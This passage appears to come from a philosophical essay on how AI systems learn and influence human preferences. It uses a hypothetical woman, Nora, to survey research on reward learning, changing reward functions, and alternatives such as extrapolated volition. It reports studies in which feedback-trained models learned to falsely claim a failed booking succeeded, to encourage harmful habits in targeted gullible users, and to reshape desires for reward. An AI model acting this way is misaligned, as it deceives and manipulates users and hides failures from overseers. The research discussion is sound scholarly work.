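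The observer can do better against confirmation bias, in which a user who expects something to be good tends to overlook its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the user's favorite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one who was already confident carries on. The test would not work on gloomy Nora, because she notices every bad evening and would give up on television just as the cheerful woman would. The proofs concern idealized users, and the method deliberately spoils someone's evenings, which raises the question of what a machine may do to people to learn about them.

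### Separating what people want from how they err

An older result applies even if the machine can predict everything a person will do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. Her behavior is the product of both, and many different pairs fit it perfectly. Here are three for Nora:

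| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| Television more than conversation | She does what gets her what she wants. |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit. |
| Conversation more than television | She does the opposite of what would get her what she wants. |

The third pair is absurd, but the record of her evenings doesn't rule it out. Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help. We can construct crude pairs like those in the table from Nora's behavior with very little extra code. A realistic account would probably need far more, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength. In one experiment they cite, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers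 affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any realistic account also has an equally simple counterpart in which the person wants the opposite and plans backwards.

The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture, which they support with informal arguments. But the basic point doesn't depend on that conjecture, and more powerful computers would not get around the problem. They compare it to David Hume's view that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. To learn what someone wants, a machine needs what they call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly.

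This is less discouraging than it sounds, since we all make such assumptions about each other and mostly agree on them. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not. Other researchers have built in particular weaknesses, such as impatience, and inferred these together with people's preferences. The 2026 papers on learners and biased users also make their own assumptions about how people err. A machine could also ask Nora whether she is shy. Strictly speaking, her answer is more behavior, and the machine would have to assume that she is honest and knows herself fairly well. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the machine can't establish it just by watching her.

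We can make assumptions about how people err without assuming anything about what is good. For example, we can believe that people rarely do the opposite of what they want without having any opinion on whether conversation is good. But suppose an engineer assumes that anyone who avoids company must be shy, because he can't imagine not wanting friends. His own view of what is worth having then determines what the machine infers that Nora wants. Enoch suspected that philosophers did something similar when they corrected people's desires.

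### Russell's reasons for speaking of preferences

Russell has since proposed building machines around uncertainty about what people want. In Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he restates three principles from his book *Human Compatible* (2019):

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
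3. Its evidence about them comes ultimately from human behavior.

Russell thinks the second principle makes machines safer. A machine that is sure of its goal has reason to stop people from interfering, but one that is unsure has reason to ask first and to let people switch it off. A machine that can't tell which of the four women Nora is should hesitate before declining all her invitations for her. Russell's framework can be extended to people who act irrationally or don't know their own preferences.

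An earlier statement of the principles, in Scientific American, used the word "values" where Russell now favors "preferences". He explains why in a passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*. Critics had asked whose values he meant to install, as if he planned to give every machine his own morality. He meant "value" in the economist's sense, a measure of how desirable anything is to someone, "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, and to remain aware that their predictions may be wrong.

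This is a good answer to the charge that he wants to impose his morality on everyone. But the life Nora "would prefer" could be the one she favors now, the one she would favor if well informed, or the one she would be gladdest to have led. Using the word "preference" avoids a moral judgment, but the designer still has to decide which of her preferences count.

In *Humanity Compatible*, Wright (2023) objects that Russell's approach misunderstands people who act against their own judgment. If someone refuses a treatment she needs because she fears the pain, Wright argues, a machine concerned only with preferences would have to treat her refusal as a mistake that better information would correct. It might then conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and manipulate her into having it. A follower of Kant would say that she knows she ought to have the treatment and is giving in to fear.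 The shy woman who stays home from dinner is in much the same position.

The first part of this objection seems too strong, because a machine that models a person's planner separately can represent her as giving in to fear. But as Wright argues, correctly identifying what someone wants doesn't entitle a machine to override what she has decided.

### Inferring values from other values

Nora's evenings provide no evidence about most of what she cares about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so nobody could learn from his behavior that he doesn't want one there. Statistics about other people sometimes help. Spotify can predict that a listener will like a band they have never heard, and a similar method might predict whether someone will like cheesecake.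 Such statistics are less useful for unprecedented events, or for choices that depend heavily on someone's personal circumstances.

His answer is that people's values are connected. If Miriam doesn't want the flu and thinks a vaccine would help, a machine can infer that she wants the vaccine. It can also reason in the other direction, from the fact that she got the shot to her wish to avoid the flu. In an appendix, he offers a formula:

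V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

V(o) is how much a person values an outcome o in total, and r(o) is how much she values it for its own sake. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x. Suppose Nora values her sister's being well at 10 and being unwell at 0. If regular conversation would raise the chance that her sister is well from 50 to 80 percent, its impact is 8 − 5, or 3. A machine could then tell Nora that conversation is worth at least 3 to her, provided she doesn't dislike it for its own sake, even if she has never thought of it this way.

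That is useful, and it uses information that a bare list of scores leaves out. But the machine has only worked out the kind of advice that a desire theorist could already give Nora, which is to talk for her sister's sake. Her friend's claim was about r(conversation), and the formula takes r as given. De Font-Reaulx himself quotes Hume's example of exercise, in which the chain of reasons ends at avoiding pain. Reasoning from one value to another can uncover basic desires that a person already has, such as Nora's concern for her sister, but it can't show that she should acquire a new one.

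It also leaves open what to do about false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he thinks smoking is harmless, and suggests that engineers and philosophers will have to work on such questions together.

*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) explains why it is so hard to learn what to want for its own sake. Learning means adjusting something by a standard of success. If a machine adjusts its final goal by some standard, meeting that standard was its final goal all along. The same reasoning seems to apply to Nora. Petersen proposes starting with a vague final goal and making it more precise. Scrooge may always have wanted to be happy, and found out late that happiness had more to do with good cheer than with hoarding money. Nora may likewise want a good life and discover that conversation is part of it.

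Petersen thinks people make their aims more precise by looking for whatever fits best with their other desires and beliefs. But like the coherence account of changing desires, this gives Nora no guidance if she is content with television. Petersen also warns of "thinkful wishing", in which a mind adjusts its goals to match what it can easily get, as the fox did with the grapes. We need some standard besides fit to say that this is a poor way to make "a good life" more precise.

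### More data, or a different place to look

Researchers rarely discuss what would count as such a standard. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They report that 79 percent of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82 percent use preferences as a proxy for values, and 87 percent use some form of utility maximization. They argue that the field has adopted a view of human beings from economics without examining it.

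The exact figures call for some caution. The sample ends in 2024 and was likely to favor preferences, because the reviewers found papers by following citations to four influential works, most of them about learning from human feedback. Two readers scored each paper. They agreed about 85 percent of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or principles, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The finding that preferences dominate therefore seems fairly secure within this literature, but the claim that 53 percent of papers treat values as fixed is much weaker.

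Smart and colleagues want researchers to learn from anthropology and to study values as parts of particular cultures. That would give a machine a better account of why Nora's family never talked. But the machine would still be learning what people value, and a culture can be wrong about conversation just as Nora can. Their criticism of preferences therefore differs from that of Nora's friend, who thinks conversation would be good for Nora whatever her culture thought of it.

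We can separate the two complaints by assuming that the data problem is solved. A machine now knows how Nora would respond to every life open to her, what she would want with any amount of information, how each of her desires arose, and which of her choices were slips. Many desire theorists would say that the machine then has all the evidence it needs about her good, though they would still disagree about which of her possible preferences count. On their view, the gap of 2.2 was a poor guide because the machine knew too little about Nora.

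An objective list theorist would say that the machine still hasn't learned whether conversation is worth wanting. He can use the data as evidence of what is good, as Reichlin does, but he would not conclude from Nora's indifference alone that conversation isn't worth wanting.

Both theorists would start by finding out more about the woman who has never tried conversation and the one who is shy. They disagree about the fourth woman if she knows exactly what conversation is like and still judges it worthless. A desire theorist who trusts informed preferences would tell the machine to stop looking, because there is nothing more to learn about whether conversation is good for her in itself. The objective list theorist would say that she might be wrong, and that the machine can't find out whether she is by studying her preferences further.

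## What a machine should do when it can change what people want

A machine that learns about Nora's preferences will usually affect them too, because whatever it shows her or asks her becomes part of her life. If its designers reward it for keeping her satisfied, it can earn that reward by giving her what she wants or by changing her until she wants something it can easily provide.

Suppose a system earns one point for every evening that leaves Nora satisfied. If it does nothing, the garden satisfies her on 70 percent of evenings. It could draw her into an endless feed of short videos. The feed would irritate her at first, satisfying her on only 30 percent of the first 20 evenings, but on 95 percent once she was used to it. Over 100 evenings, the garden earns 70 points and the feed earns 6 + 76, or 82. The system could also draw her into conversation with her sister and the neighbors. That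 takes longer to learn and depends on other people's moods, so suppose it satisfies her on 40 percent of the first 40 evenings and 85 percent after that. Conversation earns 16 + 51, or 67, so the system chooses the feed.

The designers need not have intended any of this, because a contented viewer earns the system as many points as a contented gardener.

Designers could make the system plan less far ahead. The feed overtakes the garden only after 52 evenings, so a system that planned for a month would leave Nora alone. But some kinds of influence bring the system an immediate reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a reader's attention today but makes her trust the site less later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, and YouTube explored longer horizons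 partly to avoid this. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

### Scores that change along the way

Engineers usually describe a task like this as a Markov decision process. A single reward function scores every step, and the machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each state of mind the person could be in. In their model, the machine's actions can change her state of mind as well as the world around her.

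That leaves open which reward function should score each step. One natural answer is the one she has at the time:

U = R₁(step 1) + R₂(step 2) + … + Rₙ(step n)

Here Rₜ is her reward function at step t. This seems fair because it uses her rating of each moment as she lives it, but one of Carroll and colleagues' own examples shows how it can go wrong.

An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Treat each step as a day. At the start, Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories 10 and a day with them −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives a day with them 100 and a day without them −100. If the system stops, he goes back to normal. Over three days, the totals are:

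| Whose scores count | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories daily |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's on each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

If each day is scored by Bob's preferences on that day, then from the third day on the system scores higher for having turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Scoring every day by his initial preferences protects him, but only because he was in his normal state when the system found him. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one under the same rule, and would turn him back if he somehow recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

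A larger negative number than −100 might better reflect how much Bob hates the prospect, but Bob the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers in reply, and this could go on forever.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a machine to serve someone whose reward function can change.

| Definition | Whose scores count | Main difficulty |
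|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Pays the machine to make her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Locks her in, and may still change her for the worse |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but the machine may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
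| Myopic | Hers now, one step ahead | Still favors clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged | One set that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimous | Every set she could come to have | A single objection blocks everything |

Current recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the real-time definition. Training on human feedback resembles the final one, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

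A machine that follows the initial definition can change people in a way the definition's supporters might not expect. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was miserable.

The unanimous definition is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The machine may act only in ways that every reward function the person could have rates at least as highly as inaction, and it picks the best of these. This rules out harm as judged by any self the person could become, or by the current one. But Bob at the start objects to any exposure, and Bob the conspiracy theorist objects to less of it, so the machine can often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight definitions either leads to bad influence in some case or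 is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are tiny and don't prove that another definition would fail. However, they assume that the machine knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how they change, so better data wouldn't remove the difficulty.

A ninth definition of the same kind may do no better, for a more general reason. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She wants no nudges while she is tired, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob, so no rule that uses only those numbers can treat the two differently. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, although nudging her may be paternalistic.

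An engineer could reply that the description must have left out something relevant. That seems right, and belief is an obvious candidate. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, and his later scores may depend on them. Carroll and colleagues count beliefs, moods and preferences together as a person's state of mind, because present methods of learning rewards can't easily separate them. They suggest that designers could score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. That might well settle Bob's case. But Nora may have no false beliefs about the feed. She could know exactly how it works, how many hours it takes up and who makes money from it, and have come to like it anyway.

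### What researchers have measured

Since then, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) has proposed governing how preferences develop instead of satisfying fixed ones, and other researchers have measured influence directly.

Training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate users, at least simulated ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small language model that had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. They retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving. In one setting, a booking tool failed unseen by the user, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another, users wanted support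 for a harmful habit such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the habit.

The model learned this even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement. It identified those users by cues in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Adding safety examples during training did little to stop the harmful behavior but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

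The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward such behavior. It also provides little evidence about lasting changes in desire. The false booking changed what users believed, and the users with harmful habits already wanted what the model encouraged. No simulated conversation ran for more than two rounds, which is too short for a user to acquire a new taste.

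*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations that real users had during one week of December 2025 with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Claude models rated the conversations, and more than 95 percent of their ratings fell within one severity level of a human's. The study distinguishes between beliefs, values and actions. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about forests, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view.

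Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such effects, since a transcript seldom shows what a person did next. The most common severe potential was for false beliefs, in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential for distorted value judgments or actions was rarer, but still above 0.01 percent. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some such effect, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they also found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent, signs that users had acted against their own values. They detected no completed distortion of anyone's value judgments in that week, though a person whose values had shifted might not notice or mention it.

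They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average. When there were signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average if users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own. Users in these last two groups often expressed regret. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote, and said afterward that "it wasn't me".

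A company that trained directly on these ratings would therefore reward some of the wrong conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, the program that scores answers during training, on 360 invented requests likely to draw out harmful answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the share that were harmful. That is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model still did not reliably discourage harmful answers.

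Sharma and colleagues also cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that flattering assistants made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. If Nora complained to such an assistant about her sister, she might become less inclined to call. This could be a change in belief, if she became surer that the quarrel was her sister's fault, or a change in how much she wanted to make up. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomized trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people who used an AI over a sustained period showed no discernible long-term gain in well-being. That is a reason to doubt that Nora would gain much if the machine itself kept her company in the evenings.

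A machine that tried to persuade Nora would probably be good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British firm, whose median experience was about 10,000 conversations. AI shifted people's attitudes by 5.9 percentage points more than the canvassers did (95 percent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5) and was also better at getting people to donate real money.

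Here too it is hard to say what changed. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including explaining what a donation achieves, stirring emotion, and making people expect to regret not giving. A donor who learns that her ten dollars will do more than she thought may want exactly what she wanted before, while one who gives because the conversation moved her may have come to care about something new. The ratings don't distinguish these cases, and none of the studies here followed people long enough to show that an AI had given them a lasting desire for something for its own sake.

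### Four policies for Nora's machine

Nora's system can leave her in the garden, draw her into conversation or draw her into the feed. Most people would let it do more to interest her in conversation than in the feed, and a good policy should explain why.

**Never influence her.** This policy keeps Nora out of the feed, but it also keeps her out of conversation and may stop the machine from mentioning a concert she would love. It is also hard to state precisely, because influence means a difference from what would have happened anyway. For an assistant, the baseline could be a machine that stays switched off. But a recommender has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll and colleagues had to pick ordinary news, somewhat arbitrarily, as the inactive choice.

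A designer could forbid the machine to choose actions *because* they would change Nora's desires, but still allow actions that change them as a side effect. But a system that picked videos purely by how long people watch them could change her tastes without any model of her tastes. A designer could also adopt the unanimous rule, and allow only influence that none of her possible selves objects to. If the present Nora minded losing her evenings, that rule would block both the feed and conversation. If she were indifferent to how she spent them, it could allow either. Because the rule depends on whether she would object, it can block good influence and allow bad influence.

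**Follow her present wishes.** This works well if Nora starts using the machine before she starts using the feed. She wants to garden, so the machine helps her garden, and it can also help her become better company for her sister if she asks. But if she has already spent two years on the feed and now wants little else, the machine will bring her more of it. Asking her again every month won't help, since she will keep giving the same answer.

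It can also be unclear which wishes count as present. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. The assistant must either disregard an instruction she gave for this very situation or overrule what she wants now. Pettigrew's weights could be used to compromise between her earlier and later wishes, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

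**Follow her later approval.** Under this policy the machine could take some chances on Nora's behalf, such as ordering the cheesecake or arranging a dinner, and see whether she was glad. But if the feed changes what she wants, it can also lead her to approve of the change. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, people later regretted many of the cases in which they had acted out of character. But they failed to recognize the cases in which the assistant had changed what they believed, because they were judging by the new beliefs.

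The policy works better if the machine waits. It could ask Nora what she thought of the feed after a month without it, when any craving had worn off. It would have to test her desire for conversation the same way, though a month alone might dull that too. If she still missed her sister's company but not the videos, that would be decent but not conclusive evidence that the desire for company had become her own and the desire for videos hadn't. A feed that influenced her thoroughly enough could leave her missing it for years, and the designer, rather than Nora, would have chosen how long to wait.

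**Follow her wishes about her own wishes.** Many people have wishes about what they want. Nora might wish that she looked forward to her sister's visits and be appalled at the idea of looking forward to the feed. The machine would then have her permission to interest her in conversation and clear instructions to keep her away from the videos. None of the other policies distinguishes these two changes so directly. Carroll and colleagues grant that their framework can't state such wishes explicitly, because its reward functions don't score changes from one reward function to another. They suggest that adding such scores could help.

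The policy offers little guidance if Nora has no such wishes. As first described, she was content in the garden and had no views about what she ought to want. A machine could ask her, but if it is good at persuasion, the way it asks can influence her answer. The tests of autonomy might rule out some of those answers, though not all.

It also matters when Nora has the wish. If the machine goes by what she wants to want at the moment, it can satisfy her by changing those wishes too. If it goes by what she wanted to want before they met, it can't satisfy her that way, but it may keep her from revising those wishes. The Nora who grew up on a silent farm might have wished never to need anybody, and the machine would hold her to that for life.

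This policy still seems the best default of the four, provided that Nora can revise her wishes, that the machine tells her what it is trying to do, and that it leaves her higher-order wishes alone. But these conditions come from ideas about honesty and self-government, not from the aim of satisfying as many of her preferences as possible. The policy also lets the machine encourage a desire only if Nora already wishes she had it, and gives no basis for saying that she should.

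### Why satisfaction alone can't decide

The provisos might be unnecessary if a theory of preference satisfaction could supply them itself. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke doubts that it can. She examines preference utilitarianism, the theory that an action is morally good if and only if it maximizes the overall satisfaction of preferences. One can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it, or produce a satisfied preference by changing what someone wants to fit the world. The theory as stated gives no reason to favor either.

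Zinke thinks the second method is sometimes right. Suppose Ann, a teenager with a terrible voice, longs to be a pop star. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents should try to interest her in painting or sports. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her husband wants the sea. They can afford only one trip and want to go together, so a friend who wanted both of them to be satisfied would try to change one of their minds.

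But the same theory implies that using something much like the desire machine would be good, and that we would be obliged to plug everyone else into it too. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, we would all passionately want it to be even.

A natural objection is that the machine would frustrate people's higher-order preferences against having their desires tampered with. Zinke answers that the machine could change those preferences first, starting with the highest-order one that stood in the way and working down. By the time it reached Ann's dream of being a pop star, she would no longer mind. Zinke allows one exception, a preference against any interference with that very preference, which the machine could not remove without violating it. But one frustrated preference would hardly outweigh all the satisfaction the machine produced.

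A utilitarian could still say that real machines are not this good. They would leave people half changed and frightened, and everyone who heard about it would worry about being next. These are strong reasons against building one now, but they get weaker as the machines improve.

Zinke considers a principle that would do better: satisfy people's actual preferences first, and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. It protects most people from the machine and lets Ann's parents buy her some paints. But she finds no reason within preference utilitarianism to put existing preferences first, though one may exist. The reasons that come to mind concern autonomy or being the author of one's own desires, and the theory values neither for its own sake. Barry and others would reject her starting point by denying that new satisfied desires are a benefit, but they would then have to answer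 Dietz's objections to the reactive view.

The principle still leaves the machine a choice in Nora's family. Her sister wants long talks with her, and Nora wants to be in the garden. Nobody can fully satisfy both, so the principle lets the machine change what one of them wants, as it did with the honeymoon. The machine could make Nora love the talks or make her sister happy with a few polite words over the fence. If the new desires were equally strong and equally well satisfied, the two changes would be equally good according to preference utilitarianism. Nora's friend would choose the talks, because she thinks both sisters would otherwise be missing something.

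## Proposals to give machines a target other than preferences

Satisfaction alone doesn't determine which sister a machine should change, and some researchers would give machines a different aim. Their oldest proposal stays closest to preferences, since the machine would still aim at what people would want under much better conditions than their own.

### What humanity would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful machine should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where the wishes of these improved people agreed. What Yudkowsky calls a person's "volition" can differ from what the person decides. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki page *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Fred wants a diamond and asks for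 box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If you know the diamond is in box B, you help him by handing him box B.

The machine would learn Nora's volition by modeling her mind and working out how it would change. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference website Arbital, lists three kinds of change: more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better self-understanding, perhaps with more self-control. It names Railton's view, on which a better-informed self advises the actual person, as one of the most similar ideas in academic philosophy.

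Growing up together is a condition that Railton's version lacks. A Nora who had spent years arguing and living alongside everyone else might well love conversation. But the procedure for finding out whether conversation is worth wanting would then consist largely of conversation, and a hermit could fairly object that it was biased toward that result. If people's improved wishes still conflicted over how to spend an evening, the machine would have no guidance for Nora.

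The theory deals well with pills that change a person's values. According to Arbital, a pill that made you think murder was right would not make it right, because "right" refers to what your present mind would endorse after extrapolation, not what an altered mind would. For the same reason, Nora's delight with life in the desire machine would not count in the machine's favor. But this protects her only if the extrapolation starts early enough. After two years on the feed, it would start from a mind the feed had shaped, and more knowledge might or might not undo the effect.

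Arbital also suggests an answer to Enoch's question about why anyone should correct desires. People can miscount the apples on a table, and a recount helps, even though being six is not a property of any one apple. A person's present thinking about value may likewise be an error-prone attempt at a long calculation that extrapolation would finish. This explains why correction matters without assuming that goodness is a separate property of things. However, people who count apples are all doing the same calculation. If Nora and her sister are doing different ones, each could get her own right, and Nora's friend would have no grounds for saying that Nora had missed anything.

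The extrapolation also has to include good arguments and leave out anything that merely changes minds, such as a flickering pattern that disrupts the brain. Arbital leaves this distinction to standards the person herself would endorse. It is hard to say whether the extrapolation would include a year of long evenings with her sister.

Several critics doubt that people's wishes would converge. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random grid in a mathematical game will eventually go blank. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help us discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims at human flourishing but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent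 endpoint.

*Position* (2026) objects that Yudkowsky's proposal is "volitional all the way down", which leaves wants as the only standard for judging that the machine has gone wrong. If the machine concluded that an improved humanity would approve of kind lies, it would tell them. It might falsely tell Nora that her sister had been asking for her. *Position* would instead hold machines to minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and obedience to predictable rules, since almost any set of goals depends on these. Those standards would rule out the lie, but they include no view on conversation, because *Position* leaves people to their different values above the minimum.

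Nobody has built or tested a machine of this kind, so whether humanity's improved wishes would agree about much is still a guess. Yudkowsky noted in the 2004 paper that his thinking had changed slightly within two days. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only for an extremely advanced system whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it a complicated aim.

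### Standards for a machine's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, make a broader case against preferences. They attribute four assumptions to what they call the preferentist approach:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and engineers should design and analyze machines by that standard.
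3. A machine serves one person well by maximizing the satisfaction of her preferences.
4. A machine serves many people well by maximizing the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They challenge all four. The criticism that matters most for Nora is that a preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason. Nora may choose the garden over a dinner party because she loves quiet or because she is afraid of boring people. The ranking is the same either way, but knowing her reason would help a machine predict whether she would enjoy a quiet supper for two.

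Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from values such as honesty, beauty and health. Philosophers call these "thick" concepts because they both describe and evaluate. A machine could therefore model a choice in three stages. The person judges the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing doesn't settle how the options compare. Someone who must choose between a free country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find that neither is better and that they aren't equal either. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives every option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

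They propose instead that each machine meet the standards appropriate to its role. A good general assistant, they suggest, admits that it is unsure what a person wants and doesn't claim to know which of two very different lives is better. It lets the person's values change without manipulating them, and it won't help the person harm others. This assistant would tell Nora what a more sociable life involves and help her think it over, but it could never give her the friend's advice, because it would stay neutral about which life was best.

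Other roles might allow more influence over what people want. We expect a music teacher to try to make her pupils love music, and people could agree to let a machine try to make anyone who signs up love conversation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of machine to negotiate its standards. Where negotiation is impractical, designers could use standards that those people would accept. The proposal draws on contractualism, the view associated with Rawls and Scanlon that principles have authority because people could justify them to each other.

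That makes the proposal fairer than letting a company decide, but agreement doesn't establish what is worth wanting. People might agree that machines should stay silent about conversation even though conversation is good. If the agreement is hypothetical, someone has to decide how informed and reasonable the imagined negotiators are, just as someone had to choose among the informed versions of Nora.

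Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report no test of their own, but they argue that current training already works partly as they recommend. When raters compare a chatbot's answers, they usually judge how well each answer follows the instructions or avoids harm, not which one they would personally enjoy. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. These methods provide some evidence that machines can learn stated standards, but much less that an assistant could distinguish growth in Nora's values from manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to make that distinction.

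### Asking what people care about

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds companies, markets and governments to the problem. For example, a user wants meaningful connection. The platform measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. The revenue figures don't show whether the user spent an evening connecting with someone or scrolling the feed.

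Edelman and colleagues propose a family of "thick models of value", which record what people care about, why, and how one value bears on another. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant that she is interested in healthy living. An assistant using a thick model would ask what she cares about in health, and might learn that she wants vitality and joy in moving around, whereas one that treated healthy living as a quantity to maximize might try to improve her blood tests.

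The machine might ask Nora what she pays attention to on a good day. If she says she likes noticing small changes in a plant and working out what it needs, the machine could suggest that listening to her sister might offer something similar. This would give her a way to care about listening for its own sake, but it starts from a value she already has. The grammar doesn't exclude roof tiles either, since a devoted tile-counter can describe patient attention to each tile as something she cherishes for its own sake.

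Some thick models also include ways to compare values. One value may improve on another by correcting an omission in it, or by explaining when each of two conflicting values should give way. For example, respect for the person you are talking to might settle a conflict between honesty and tact.

The most developed example that Edelman and colleagues describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord and others designed. It works as follows:

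1. A language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should handle a difficult request, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.
2. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply. Some people who began by wanting to quote the Bible at her came to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more experience of life.
3. Participants judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation.
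4. An algorithm combines these judgments into a graph and picks out the values that participants collectively rank as wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging evidence that people who disagree about abortion can accept a common procedure. The survey doesn't show that the winning values were wiser than the others, or that a machine would follow them, because the method stops before anyone uses the values to write replies. The interviewer may also have influenced what people said they cared about. Edelman and colleagues say that how to tell genuine moral help from subtle manipulation is an open problem, and that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

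They don't say which values are correct, so they don't offer an objective list. But the word "wiser" can take them beyond preferences. If participants mean only that they would approve of the change, the graph records one more kind of preference. If they mean that a person who made the change would see something she had missed, they could be wrong, and critics of desire theories have long argued that such mistakes are possible.

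### Limits on how far a machine may change people

Kanwal and Tran build the change in a person's preferences into the machine's task. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. They then write

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

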